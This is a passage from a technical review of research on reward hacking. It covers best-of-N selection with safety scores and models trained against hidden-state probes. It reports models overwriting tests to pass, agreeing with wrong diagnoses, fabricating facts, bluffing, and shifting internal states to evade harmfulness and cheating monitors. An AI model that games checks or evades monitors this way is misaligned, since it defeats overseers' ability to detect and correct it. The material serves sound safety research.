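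The selector can do worse than random choice when the score's errors depend on quality and vary most among the worst answers, even if the errors follow a bell curve. In one simulation, quality declined with more samples even though the score put 82.8% of pairs in the right order. A safety score could plausibly have errors of this kind. Refusals tend to use stock phrases, so their scores may cluster closely, while harmful answers differ much more in length, tone and content. Pairwise accuracy doesn't show whether the harmful answers' scores are also more spread out.

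### The hacking threshold and the four regimes

Khalaf and colleagues define the *hacking threshold* as the amount of selection beyond which true quality falls even though the score keeps rising. For best-of-N, the threshold is a number of samples. Not every score has one. They describe four regimes, which depend on how true quality changes with the score at the two ends of the score's range.

| Regime | Quality at the bottom of the range | Quality at the top | Effect of more samples |
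|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises with the score | Rises with the score | Keeps helping |
| Reward hacking | Rises with the score | Falls as the score rises | Helps, then hurts |
| Reward grokking | Falls as the score rises | Rises with the score | Hurts, then helps |
| Immediate decline | Falls as the score rises | Falls as the score rises | Hurts from the start |

True quality can turn more than once as the number of samples grows, although Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that it can turn at most once. Suppose half the answers are safe below the 90th percentile of the score, all are safe between the 90th and 99th, none are safe between the 99th and 99.99th, and all are safe above that. The formula for V(*N*) then gives a 54% chance of a safe answer with one sample, 76% with 20, 10% with 1,000 and 99% with 50,000, so quality turns twice. Gui and colleagues prove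 the weaker result that V(*N*) has no more turning points than Q(*u*). The four regimes therefore cover scores whose quality curve turns at most once, and a developer can't assume that a given score is one of these.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) reaches the same four patterns by treating selection as a contest between two groups, correct and incorrect answers. The argument works equally well for safe and harmful answers. Going from one sample to two helps exactly when a safe answer outscores a harmful one more than half the time. Du and colleagues found that their safety ranker had a pairwise accuracy of 88% to 90%, so a second sample is guaranteed to help. With very many samples, the result depends on which group has the higher extreme scores.

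If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the group with the wider spread eventually wins, even if its average is lower. Write μ for a group's average score and σ for its standard deviation. When harmful answers have the lower average but the wider spread, the best harmful score catches up with the best safe score at roughly

*n** ≈ exp[(μ_safe − μ_harmful)² / (2(σ_harmful − σ_safe)²)]

Three rankers can all order 89% of pairs correctly and still behave very differently under repeated sampling. If the safe and harmful scores are equally spread out, harmful answers never catch up. If the harmful scores are one and a half times as spread out as the safe ones, the formula gives about 18,000 samples for harmful answers to catch up. If they are twice as spread out, it gives 43. The formula leaves out correction terms, so these figures could be off by a factor of ten, but the three rankers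 would still differ greatly.

Real reward models often have the unfavorable pattern. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often had a wider spread.

Actual declines were rarer when Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. The answers in the top eighth of the scores were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing code. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at two samples and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at 32. With another, InternLM2-7B, accuracy fell from the start, by 17 points in total. Ordinary ranking accuracy was also nearly as good as a measure of the top scores at predicting where limiting the number of samples would help. A good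 average result is therefore useful evidence in practice, although it can't rule out failure at larger numbers of samples.

Selecting with the hidden-state reward of Guo and colleagues, described earlier, gave steadily better results on MATH as the number of samples rose to 64. A hidden-state score can therefore remain useful over a fairly large number of samples. But that test measured correct reasoning, and a safety score may make quite different errors.

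### Contamination and amplification

Some systems filter answers for safety and then rank those that pass by a quality score. Wachi and colleagues call it *safety hacking* when such a system returns an answer that passes the learned safety test but is unsafe. If the filter rejects every candidate, the system returns nothing, which doesn't count as safety hacking.

Safety hacking has two causes. *Contamination* is the share of harmful answers among those the filter has accepted. *Amplification* is how much maximizing the quality score further raises the chance of returning a harmful answer. A better filter reduces contamination, but even a little contamination can create a large risk if harmful answers have the highest quality scores.

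In the simulated example, each sample has a 39% chance of being safe and accepted, a 1% chance of being harmful and accepted, and a 60% chance of being rejected. Contamination, the harmful share of accepted samples, is therefore 1 in 40, or 2.5%. Safe answers have a true quality of 0.8 and harmful ones 0.2, but the quality score adds a random error that is five times as spread out for harmful answers.

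With one sample, the system returned a harmful answer in 2.3% of the trials in which it returned anything, close to the contamination rate. With 8,192 samples, it did so in 99.96% of trials, and the average true quality of its answers fell from about 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random among the accepted answers kept the rate near 2.5% regardless of the number of samples. When Wachi and colleagues gave the errors the same spread in both groups, the harmful rate fell to zero by 32 samples because the safe answers' better true quality determined which answer was selected, so the number of samples alone didn't cause the failure.

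### A bound for any number of samples

For a finite number of samples, Wachi and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the chance of safety hacking. Pick any score *t*. Let *a* be the chance that a single sample is safe, accepted and scores above *t*, and let *h* be the chance that it is harmful, accepted and scores above *t*. The chance of returning a harmful answer is then at least

(1 − *a*)^*N* − (1 − *a* − *h*)^*N*

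The first term is the chance that none of the *N* samples is a safe accepted answer above *t*. The second is the chance that none is an accepted answer above *t*, safe or harmful. The difference is the chance that at least one harmful accepted answer is above *t* and no safe one is, so a harmful answer must be selected.

Suppose that 1% of samples are harmful, are accepted, and score above every safe answer the model could give. If *t* is the highest safe score, then *a* = 0 and *h* = 0.01, and the bound becomes 1 − 0.99^*N*. The system returns a harmful answer at least 63% of the time with 100 samples and at least 99% of the time with 500.

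The corresponding upper bound is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*N* + (1 − *a* − *h*)^*N*

It can be reassuring when high-scoring safe answers are common, but less so as the number of samples grows. If 10% of samples are safe and above *t*, and one in 10,000 is harmful and above *t*, the chance of returning a harmful answer is at most about 1% with 100 samples. With 10,000 samples, the bound rises to about 63%. The actual risk may be far lower, but proving that would require knowing how often safe and harmful answers reach even higher scores.

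Low average error doesn't prevent this failure. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with only two answers, one safe and one harmful. The model gives the harmful answer with probability ε, the filter just barely accepts that answer, and the quality score ranks it slightly above the safe one. If ε is one in 10,000 and the acceptance threshold is 0.95, the filter's root-mean-square error is only 0.0095. The error in the quality score can be smaller still, because any lead over the safe answer is enough for the harmful one to be selected. Yet with 30,000 samples the system returns the harmful answer 95% of the time. The number of samples needed to reach a given failure rate is proportional to 1/ε, so halving ε only doubles that number.

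This example is artificial, and few services would generate 30,000 answers to one request, but it shows that no average accuracy short of perfection is enough by itself. A developer also needs to know how the highest-scoring harmful answers compare with the highest-scoring safe ones, which can vary by prompt. If harmful answers dominate the highest scores on 5% of prompts, the overall rate of safety hacking reaches at least 5% as more answers are sampled, even if the system handles every other prompt perfectly.

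### Extending the bound to a pure safety ranker

The bound also applies to a pure safety ranker, by a short derivation that is not in the paper by Wachi and colleagues. Such a ranker is the special case in which the filter accepts every answer and the safety score replaces the quality score. Then *a* is the chance that a sample is safe and has a safety score above *t*, and *h* is the chance that it is harmful and scores above *t*. The original proof uses only two facts, that no answer is both safe and harmful and that the selector returns the accepted answer with the highest score. Both hold here, so the same formulas bound the chance that the ranker returns a harmful answer.

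The toy probe from the first section scored a short refusal at 2 and an answer with many warnings and full instructions at 3. Suppose only refusals are safe and one sample in 1,000 is an answer like the one that scored 3. The ranker then returns a dangerous answer at least 1.6% of the time with 16 samples, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000.

The derivation requires independent samples. Ordinary repeated sampling provides them, but a system that revises its answers based on their scores does not. Wachi and colleagues suggest that such a system might amplify errors more strongly, though they don't measure this.

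The bound also requires that an answer's score not depend on the other candidates. Pointwise rankers meet this condition, but the listwise safety ranker of Du and colleagues doesn't, so the bound doesn't apply to it directly. This doesn't show that listwise rankers are safer, since they can also rank a harmful answer above every safe one in the batch. Predicting how often this happens would require a different analysis or a direct test.

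There is also reason to expect a pure safety ranker to fail less often than a filter followed by a quality score. A quality score may correctly rate a harmful answer highly because it is detailed and does what the user asked, whereas a safety score has to be wrong about safety for the same answer to win. The same mathematics applies to both systems, but failure rates measured in experiments on one do not transfer to the other.

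### What happened with real language models

Wachi and colleagues tested the filter-then-rank system on 714 harmful prompts from three public collections. The 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 generated 256 answers to each prompt. Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to classify unsafe text, filtered the answers, and a reward model called Beaver ranked the ones it accepted. A separate classifier from the HarmBench project then checked whether the returned answer was harmful.

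The system can return a harmful answer if the filter accepts only harmful candidates, or if it accepts both safe and harmful ones and a harmful one has the highest quality score. More samples should make the first case rarer, because a safe answer is more likely to turn up, but they can make the second more common.

| Filter and reward model | Samples | Harmful answers returned | No safe candidate accepted | Harmful outscored safe |
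|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 256 | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 256 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 1 | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 256 | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

(The percentages leave out cases where the filter rejected everything, and some parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

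With Beaver, the safety hacking rate rose from 9.1% to 13.4% as the number of samples increased, although cases with no safe candidate became much rarer. By 256 samples, nearly all the failures were cases where a safe answer was available but the system did not choose it. When Wachi and colleagues replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the same answers and filter decisions, the rate instead fell from 9.1% to 6.8% with more sampling. The two versions differed only in how they ranked the accepted answers.

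The scores fit the theory. A larger share of harmful answers than of safe ones scored at the top of Beaver's range, and the reverse was true for Skywork. But 256 samples are too few to tell what would happen to Skywork with many more.

The increase with Beaver was also modest, at 4.3 percentage points over a 256-fold increase in sampling, compared with a rise from 2.3% to nearly 100% in the simulation. With a different filter, ShieldGemma, the rise was 2.7 points, and the two rates had standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. Wachi and colleagues treat that result as supporting evidence, not as a second demonstration. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, so some answers it labeled harmful may have been safe, and some it labeled safe may have been harmful.

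The experiments show that selection can favor harmful answers even without an attacker. But they used filters and reward models, not a hidden-state ranker like the one Du and colleagues built, and no one has measured how often a hidden-state safety ranker would favor harmful answers.

### Limiting how hard the system selects

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer samples. Khalaf and colleagues call such restraint *hedging*, and their HedgeTune method looks for the point where true quality stops rising. It can set the number of samples, or keep that number fixed and make the choice less strict by picking answer *i* with probability proportional to exp(λ*s*ᵢ), where *s*ᵢ is the answer's score. With λ = 0 the choice is random, and with a very large λ the selector always picks the highest-scoring answer. A third option is to draw the number of samples from a Poisson distribution, which closely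 approximates the best possible trade-off between a high score and staying near the model's usual answers.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy score wrong only for the top 5%. With about 50 or more samples, choosing λ well raised true quality by about 10% over plain best-of-N.

HedgeTune needs true scores for a set of calibration answers, which might come from a stronger and more expensive judge. This is a serious difficulty for safety because harmful answers that score near the top are rare, so the judge may have to label thousands of answers to find a few. A setting calibrated on ordinary requests may also be wrong for a jailbreak, which changes the mix of answers.

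Gui and colleagues tested a similar idea by choosing a cap on the number of samples using half of the data and measuring its effect on the other half. In the six combinations where the top scores were unreliable, the cap improved accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points compared with always using 32 samples. Across all 65 combinations, the gain was under one point. They also prove that a test on a pool of a given size can't certify the score for larger numbers of samples.

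Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. It fits two bell curves to the scores seen so far and treats the higher-scoring group as the correct answers. If the lower-scoring group is more spread out, the rule uses the formula for *n** to decide when to stop sampling. The rule improved accuracy where extra sampling was lowering it. For a safety score, the main risk is a cluster of harmful answers with high scores, which the rule would count as safe. Yano and colleagues acknowledge that cases where wrong answers score higher on average need further work.

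### Staying close to the model's own answers

Another way to restrain selection is to limit how far it moves from the model's usual mix of answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the reward model is imperfect, best-of-N gets worse once the number of samples is large enough. The paper's alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, penalizes the selector for concentrating on a few answers. With this penalty, extra samples stop raising the score past a certain point, and true quality doesn't decline.

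They also prove a limit on every method that works only from samples and their scores. The worst-case shortfall from the ideal grows as the reward model's typical error increases and as good answers become rarer. If 1% of the samples are good answers and the typical error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, every method has a worst case in which it falls short by at least 0.125.

Wachi and colleagues adapt this approach to safety under the name *coverage control*. Their version, constrained pessimistic sampling, chooses at random among the accepted answers. It gives higher-scoring answers more weight, but it also caps how much weight any answer can get. Let κ be the contamination rate, and let *C* measure how concentrated the final choice is, with *C* = 1 for an equal chance for every accepted sample. The chance of returning a harmful answer is at most

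κ + √((*C* − 1) κ (1 − κ))

The number of samples doesn't appear in this formula, so more sampling can't raise the risk above the bound. In the simulated example, κ was 2.5% and the main setting kept *C* at 5 or below, which gives a bound of 34%. The observed rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4%, even with 8,192 samples. With a much weaker penalty, the rate rose to 15%.

The method can't remove harmful answers the filter lets through, and it can make a good ranking less effective. With the Skywork reward model and 256 samples, it returned harmful answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain best-of-N. Skywork tended to rank safe answers highest, so selecting less strictly lost some of that benefit.

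The drawback is greater for a pure safety ranker because, without a filter, κ is the share of the model's answers that are harmful. If a jailbreak makes 80% of them harmful, a selector that stays close to the model's usual mix of answers will mostly return harmful ones. Coverage control works best when the accepted answers are already mostly safe, so it suits a ranker placed behind a good filter better than one used without a filter.

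### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, adjust individual scores instead of restraining the whole selection. Their method, *caution*, assumes that a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike the ones it usually sees. They train a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's hidden state for typical answers. On an unusual answer the prediction tends to be worse, and the method subtracts a penalty for the error:

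adjusted score = reward − λ × (size of the prediction error)²

The selector then returns the answer with the highest adjusted score. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on answers to grade-school math problems from GSM8K. They tested it on new problems of the same kind, on harder math and on BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks.

| Task | Reward alone, best result | Reward alone, 512 samples | Reward with caution, 512 samples | Caution alone, 512 samples |
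|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

At 512 samples, the caution penalty helped on all three tasks. On the two harder ones, the penalty worked better alone than combined with the reward model's scores, which suggests that those scores had become misleading there. The choice of hidden states also mattered. When the second network learned to predict the outputs of a random network instead of the reward model's hidden states, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 samples was at most 74.9%.

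Some of the improvement may come from format. In one example, the reward model's top choice out of 1,000 was a long, wrong answer that lacked the final line the prompt required. Caution moved it to 996th and moved a short, correct answer with the right format from 976th to first. A simple check for the final line might have caught the same mistake, much as Kirin's surface features matched a hidden-state probe.

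Yu and colleagues expect caution to carry over to safety, but they tested it only on reasoning. A harmless answer can be unfamiliar. If a jailbreak makes a model comply in most of its samples, the rare refusal may be the unusual answer in the batch. Whether caution penalizes that refusal would depend on the predictor's training data. A predictor trained on refusals might classify it as familiar, but might also classify a harmful answer as familiar if it shared enough of the refusals' wording.

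## What happens when a model is trained against a hidden-state score

Best-of-N can only select overrated answers that the model already writes (the winner's curse), but training can teach the model to write more of them. If overrated answers get more reward than others, each update makes them more likely, and a type of overrated answer that once appeared in one sample in a thousand can become the model's usual output.

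Most experiments that train a model against a hidden-state score concern cheating on tests, invented facts or toxic comments, and one concerns harmfulness in general. None trained a model to write harmful answers that a hidden-state safety ranker would choose, so they apply to that case only by analogy.

### Changing the text or changing the hidden states

Suppose a probe scores answers for cheating, from 0 to 1, and training rewards the model for low scores. The scores will probably fall, ideally because the model cheats less. Wong and colleagues distinguish two other explanations. In *semantic evasion*, the model still cheats but writes text that the probe would score too low even from the original model's hidden states. In *representation evasion*, also called activation obfuscation, training changes the model's hidden states so that the same text gets a lower score.

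Running the same answers through both versions of the model separates the two effects. Write s(M, y) for the probe's score on answer *y* when model M supplies the hidden states. Let M₀ be the original model and *y*₀ its answer, and let M₁ be the trained model and *y*₁ its answer. The total change in score is then

s(M₁, *y*₁) − s(M₀, *y*₀) = [s(M₀, *y*₁) − s(M₀, *y*₀)] + [s(M₁, *y*₁) − s(M₀, *y*₁)]

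The first bracket compares the old and new text in the original model. The second compares the original and trained models on the new text, and its value is the *representation drift*. If the old answer scores 0.9 in the original model, and the new answer scores 0.7 in the original model and 0.4 in the trained one, then the new text lowers the score by 0.2 and the drift lowers it by another 0.3.

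The first bracket is harder to interpret than the second because it falls both when the model stops cheating and when it cheats in a way the probe misses. Distinguishing these cases requires a check that doesn't use the probe.

A frozen scoring model computes every score from M₀, which rules out representation evasion of the score but not semantic evasion.

### Penalizing cheating with a probe

Wong and colleagues note that earlier studies found activation monitors can fail when a model is optimized against them. To study what makes this more or less likely, they trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, in three settings that rewarded bad behavior, though no prompt encouraged it.

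In the coding setting, the model earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, but it could pass by overwriting the tests. In the medical setting, each patient's question suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model earned 1 point for matching a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's wrong suggestion. In the third setting, the model wrote short biographies, and the reward for adding facts could exceed the penalty for making them up. Each experiment ran ten times with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data.

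The researchers had trained the probe on other datasets, and it read the hidden states of the model in training, not those of a frozen copy. The simplest design applied a fixed penalty to each answer that the probe flagged at its 5% false-alarm threshold. In the coding setting, the model still learned to cheat in most runs. When the researchers closed the loophole and retested the models, the models solved slightly fewer problems than before training.

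Semantic evasion came first in these runs. The model found cheating answers that the probe already missed, cheating became dominant, and the hidden states drifted only afterward. A likely reason is that any imperfect probe misses some cheating from the start, so training can reinforce those answers at once, whereas a useful change in the hidden states has to build up over many updates. Someone who examined only the finished model would find the drift and might blame it for a failure that came before it.

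Still, the training process received only the reward, so the drift must have arisen indirectly. Earlier work had suggested that an ordinary penalty wouldn't produce it.

### Why random errors do less damage

Wong and colleagues could detect cheating without the probe, so they could build artificial monitors of any accuracy by flipping a random share of the true labels. They made monitors that were right 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. The 90% and 70% monitors did as well as or better than real monitors of the same or higher accuracy, both at suppressing cheating and at preserving the model's ability to solve problems.

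An example shows how two equally accurate monitors can perform so differently. Suppose the model can write the same cheat in ten ways and uses them equally often. A real probe always catches nine of them and never catches the tenth, while a random monitor catches each of them 90% of the time. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points, minus a penalty of 3 if it is caught. Against the random monitor, every version earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. Against the real probe, nine versions earn 0.5 points and the tenth earns the full 3.5. Training therefore makes the tenth more common, until the probe that first caught 90% of cheats catches almost none.

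An honest attempt at a problem was worth about 1.25 points under the 90% monitor, assuming the code compiles, passes the tests 35% of the time and is wrongly penalized 10% of the time (0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25). Honest work therefore scored higher on average than cheating. By the same arithmetic, cheating would score higher against a random monitor that was right less than 82.5% of the time, so accuracy matters. But the calculation applies to a real probe only if its accuracy doesn't drop as the answers change.

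This suggests judging a safety score by which answers it gets wrong, as well as how many. Two scores can make the same number of mistakes on a test set, but if one makes them all on a recognizable type of answer, training can move the model toward that type. A test that reports only the total would rate the two scores equally.

### A probe built from the model's own cheating

The probe's training data came from other tasks. To include examples of the actual cheat, Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on outputs from three unmonitored coding runs. They then repeated those runs with the new probe as the monitor, and also used it in seven runs with new seeds.

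The new probe suppressed cheating in both groups. The average drift was 0.0 in the repeated runs and −0.32 (95% interval −0.36 to −0.27) in the new runs, at least as large as the −0.24 measured with the original probe. So the hidden states in the new runs had moved by about a third of the probe's scale even though cheating was suppressed. A developer who checked only for cheating would have concluded that the probe was working normally, when it had become much less sensitive in the model it was monitoring.

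The repeated runs avoided drift, but to use this method, developers would have to complete a whole training run without the monitor, collect the examples of cheating it produced, and then start again with the data in the same order. Wong and colleagues think this is probably infeasible for most production training.

### How much the score should count

If the penalty is too small, cheating still earns the model more reward than the penalty takes away, while a very large penalty makes avoiding it more important than solving the problem. To study this trade-off, Wong and colleagues divided the average size of the penalty by the rest of the reward, measured over the first 20 training steps. Runs with a higher ratio were less likely to end in cheating (a correlation of −0.65), but their probe scores tended to drift further downward (a weaker correlation of −0.24).

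The strongest design doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score. In 40% of those runs, training lowered the probe's scores at the expense of the task, and the model ended up giving only wrong answers.

*Screening* drops flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them, so the model isn't pushed away from whatever the probe detects. With probes, screening removed the drift completely, but cheating continued through semantic evasion because cheating answers that the probe didn't flag stayed in the training data and earned their full reward.

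Making the problems easier also reduced cheating. On the hard problems, which the model could solve 20% of the time at the start, all the unmonitored runs learned to cheat. On an easier set, with a starting rate of 49%, 60% of the unmonitored runs learned to cheat, and cheating took hold about 70 steps later on average. The arithmetic above gives one reason. If the model solved 60% of the problems instead of 35%, a random monitor would need an accuracy of only 70%, instead of 82.5%, for honest work to beat cheating.

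Wong and colleagues combined these lessons in the other two settings. They used easier problems and stricter thresholds, with screening for the probes and a more capable model as the text-based judge. The table compares each design with training that used no monitor.

| Setting | Monitor | Simple penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction in bad behavior | Down 22.4 points |
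| Medical chat | Text judge | Some reduction | Down 23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | Down 9 points |
| Biographies | Text judge | No reduction | Down 86.2 points |

In the medical setting, the improved probe reduced agreement with wrong diagnoses to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and lowered performance by 1.2 points. It did much worse on biographies. The probe caught 68% of the fabrications in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as the model learned to fabricate. Screening and easier material made its results on biographies slightly worse. The improved methods can't make up for a probe that misses most of the behavior, and a reliable text-based judge, where one exists, may be the better monitor.

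### Reading the score from a frozen copy

Prasad and colleagues got a much more favorable result with a frozen scoring model. They used Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on questions that call for long factual answers. One set of probes marked claims that were probably false. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each marked claim. Other probes, reading the frozen original model, scored the retractions and corrections. The reward multiplied the probe's score by two text-based grades, for legibility and for staying on topic.

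After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model writing fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made it more careful in the rest of the answer. The remaining 13 came from the corrections themselves. The system chose each correction from 32 candidates. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced the original model's false claims by roughly 31% without the extra training, so about half of the 58% reduction doesn't depend on training against the score.

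The researchers found little sign that the model had learned to fool the probes. The model could have avoided false claims by making fewer claims, but it averaged 63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. When the researchers read the probe scores from the trained model instead of the frozen copy, best-of-32 selection produced successful corrections at almost the same rate. They take this to mean that the probes still ranked the candidates in the same order. The check used one seed and compared success rates, which could match even if some rankings differed, but large differences would probably have lowered the success rate.

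When the probes were used to select among candidate corrections, the success rate also kept improving as the number of candidates rose to 256, where it was nearly 15 points higher than when the model graded its own corrections in text. Those candidates came from the original model, so the result covers selection without training. The evidence on combining the two goes only to 32 samples, where selection still slightly improved the trained model's results.

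The probes imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro's grading, and the same model also judged the final answers, so the evaluation would tend to repeat any mistakes the probes had copied from it. Prasad and colleagues checked many judgments by hand to reduce this risk. They also say further optimization might eventually make evasion easier than good behavior.

Training against a frozen scoring model can also improve real quality while pushing the text toward one narrow type. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write programming puzzles of the right difficulty for another model to learn from. A puzzle counted as useful if the second model solved it in one to three of eight attempts. Running those attempts is slow, so during training a probe on a frozen copy predicted the result instead. When the researchers ran the real attempts, the share of useful puzzles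 had risen from 10.1% to 20.0%. But the share of puzzles about a single topic, putting things in order, had grown from 32% to 74%.

Wolf and colleagues scored each puzzle with two probes and used the lower score. That kept the useful share at 17.3% but reduced the concentration only to 69%. A safety score might also concentrate outputs on one style of refusal if that style scored best, which would fit the moralizing and repeated refusals that *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* reported.

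The puzzle probe was only about 65% accurate on a test where guessing would score 50%, yet it produced a real gain. A more accurate probe doesn't guarantee a better result. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer science questions, using rewards from probes on frozen models of four sizes. The probes judged whether an answer met each item on a list of criteria.

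| Size of the frozen model | Probe's accuracy on fixed answers (macro-F1) | Trained model's final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |

Training with each of the four probes improved on the untrained model's score of 0.232, but the most accurate probe gave the smallest improvement. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes scored too many answers near the maximum, so the scores barely separated good answers from better ones. GPT-4o supplied both the probes' labels and the final scores, but human reviewers from the research team also preferred the best trained model's answers to the untrained model's in 72 of 100 comparisons.

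In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used a probe that identified a small model's correct arithmetic solutions almost perfectly. When they added the probe's score to the reward, the model's performance collapsed.

### Scoring the answers before training starts

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used a probe in a way that gives the model less opportunity to adapt to it. They sampled five replies from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to each of 10,000 toxic comments, and the probe picked the least and most toxic reply to each comment. They then trained the model with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred reply in each pair (here, the less toxic one) more likely relative to the rejected one. The probe scored the replies before training began, so changes in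 the model's text or hidden states during training could not improve the scores.

The researchers compared one probe, ten probes and an ordinary text classifier for choosing pairs. After training, they used AUROC to measure how well other probes could still detect toxicity in the model's hidden states.

| Method of choosing pairs | Toxic replies | Probes kept out of training | New probes fitted after training |
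|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The original model gave toxic replies 23% of the time, so all three methods helped. The text classifier's small lead means little, because the same classifier measured the toxicity of the results and because it led one probe by only three replies on 100 test prompts.

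Surprisingly, toxicity stayed easier to detect after training on the probes' choices than on the classifier's. Wehner and Fritz suspect that learning to tell the two replies apart encourages the model to keep the features that the probes use. The fixed pairs can explain why the model didn't evade the probes, but not why training on the classifier's pairs, also fixed, made toxicity harder to detect. With only one run per method, the difference could also be due to chance.

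They also tried the more direct approach of training through the probe, using it to limit the harm from training the model on toxic comments. The share of toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% without the probe and to 35% with it. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, but new probes fitted afterward scored between 0.957 and 0.973.

### Training against harmfulness itself

The experiment closest to a safety ranker's situation is in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, which starts with two models that would answer harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed, and an early Mistral model that had never learned to refuse. Both were trained directly against probes for harmfulness, with a separate loss term to preserve their ordinary abilities.

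In some runs, the probe was fixed. Unlike a frozen scoring model, it still read the hidden states of the model being trained. The probe's part of the loss fell to zero, meaning it scored the answers as harmless by a margin. Yet the answers to dangerous requests stayed above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The models had moved their hidden states to the harmless side of the probe's boundary while keeping most of their harmful behavior.

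A filter that applied the same probe to these models would therefore have accepted their harmful answers. A ranker might have done better because it uses only the order of the scores, but the experiment didn't test whether training preserved that order.

In other runs, the researchers refitted the probe after every model update, using the same labeled texts but the model's current hidden states. Harmfulness then fell substantially, and it stayed low on new requests and under two standard jailbreaks, although neither jailbreak was designed to evade the probe. At most 1% of the models' answers were explicit refusals. Many were harmless reinterpretations of the request. For example, when asked how to make a bomb, one model explained that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. A large share of the answers, especially from Mistral, were garbled.

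The same method gave more natural results when the aim was honesty. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probe, and the model's answers stayed coherent.

### Why the results differ

Drift probably depends partly on which model supplies the hidden states. Wong and colleagues found drift when the probe read the model being trained, while Prasad and colleagues found little sign of it when the probe read a frozen copy. But the experiments also differed in model, task, probe and reward, and neither these nor any of the other researchers changed only the source of the hidden states. Using a frozen copy also can't explain why Prasad and colleagues saw so little semantic evasion, because it doesn't prevent that kind of evasion.

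How easily the model can find good behavior may matter more for semantic evasion. In the hard coding setting, the model initially solved one problem in five, but it could always pass by overwriting the tests. A model that doubts a claim can nearly always retract it, so the model in Prasad and colleagues' system had an easy way to earn reward honestly.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, put this condition into a formula. In one of their tasks, a model has to say whether a program is correct. It earns *b* for answering "correct", which the reward never checks. It earns *r* for answering "buggy", but only with an example that makes the program fail, which it manages with probability *p*. On a buggy program, bluffing pays *b* for certain and honesty pays *pr* on average, so honesty should survive when

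*pr* / *b* > 1

If the model finds a valid example half the time, the reward for the honest answer has to be more than twice the reward for the bluff. Across seven combinations of model and task, honesty had not collapsed at the end of any run above this threshold. Below it, honesty usually collapsed unless training raised *p* quickly enough. The reward for the honest answer can also be too high. When it was three times the reward for the bluff, two models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct.

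A model can almost always write a refusal, so if the reward measured only safety, training would probably produce refusals, including to harmless requests. But training a useful assistant also requires a reward for doing what the user asks, which a refusal doesn't earn. A harmful answer that the probe misjudges as safe earns both rewards. Refusing a harmful request therefore earns less than giving an answer that evades the probe, unless the penalty for harm is large and the probe rarely misses.

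The share of the reward that depends on the probe matters too. That share was large in the harmfulness experiment, where the probe was the only signal about harm and training worked directly through it. Prasad and colleagues multiplied the probe's score by two other grades, so an illegible answer received little reward even if its probe score was high. Wolf and colleagues varied how strongly training kept the model close to its original behavior. When they loosened this constraint, they got more useful puzzles but also more repetition, and at the loosest setting for math problems the output collapsed completely.

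Bottman and Oblomkov used no probe in the reward. On one task, a probe fitted before training could still read the truth from the hidden states after the model had learned to bluff, so bad behavior alone doesn't make hidden states unreadable. This fits the view that probes tend to fail when training rewards the model for changing the hidden states they read.

### The dispute over training on model internals

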